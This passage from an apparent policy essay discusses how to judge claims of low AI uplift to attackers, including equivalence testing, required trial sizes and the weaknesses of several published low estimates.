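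Researchers can also prevent some arguments about what a result means by collecting predictions first. Experts and forecasters recorded their expectations before the laboratory result was known, so nobody could plausibly claim afterwards that the low success rates had been obvious. Policymakers could state in advance what they would do if a trial found, say, a rise of 15 percentage points.

### Is the standard as strict on low figures?

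A fair standard should also rule out presenting weak evidence as proof that AI barely helps attackers. The laboratory trial's null result is as easy to misuse as a high figure from a small planning trial.

A P value above 0.05 doesn't show that there is no effect, so a claim of low uplift needs a different test. The developer should state in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest considering this method, called equivalence testing, for claims of little or no effect. The laboratory trial's interval extends to +6.9 percentage points, so it could support a claim that AI adds less than 10 points, but not one that it adds less than five.

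Ruling out a small effect takes many participants. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in that trial, and AI makes no difference. A new trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points, and about 2,400 in each group for a rise of two. If AI instead raised success from 5% to 50%, about 16 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the effect.

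The standard is therefore harder to meet for a claim of safety than for a claim of very large uplift, even though the rules are the same. That is reasonable in a safety case, where the developer is asking others to accept a risk. But it would be unfair to demand thousands of volunteers from a researcher who only wants to report that criminals on a forum seem disappointed with AI. The evidence needed for a public warning is enough for that narrower claim.

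Several low figures fail the same requirements as the high ones. AI terms appeared in only 0.30% of the posts and comments on Dread. The list of search terms makes that count easy to repeat, but the count has no baseline and doesn't measure uplift. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but didn't say what feasibility score would have changed the verdict, so its judgement fails the fifth requirement. Beaumont's remark that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing" comes with no count or definition.

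The standard applies only to published figures, and this gap favours low estimates. A developer that tests nothing, or keeps an alarming result to itself, has no figure to check. If every trial had to be registered before it started, outsiders could at least see that a result was missing, but they wouldn't learn about tests that a company never planned to run.
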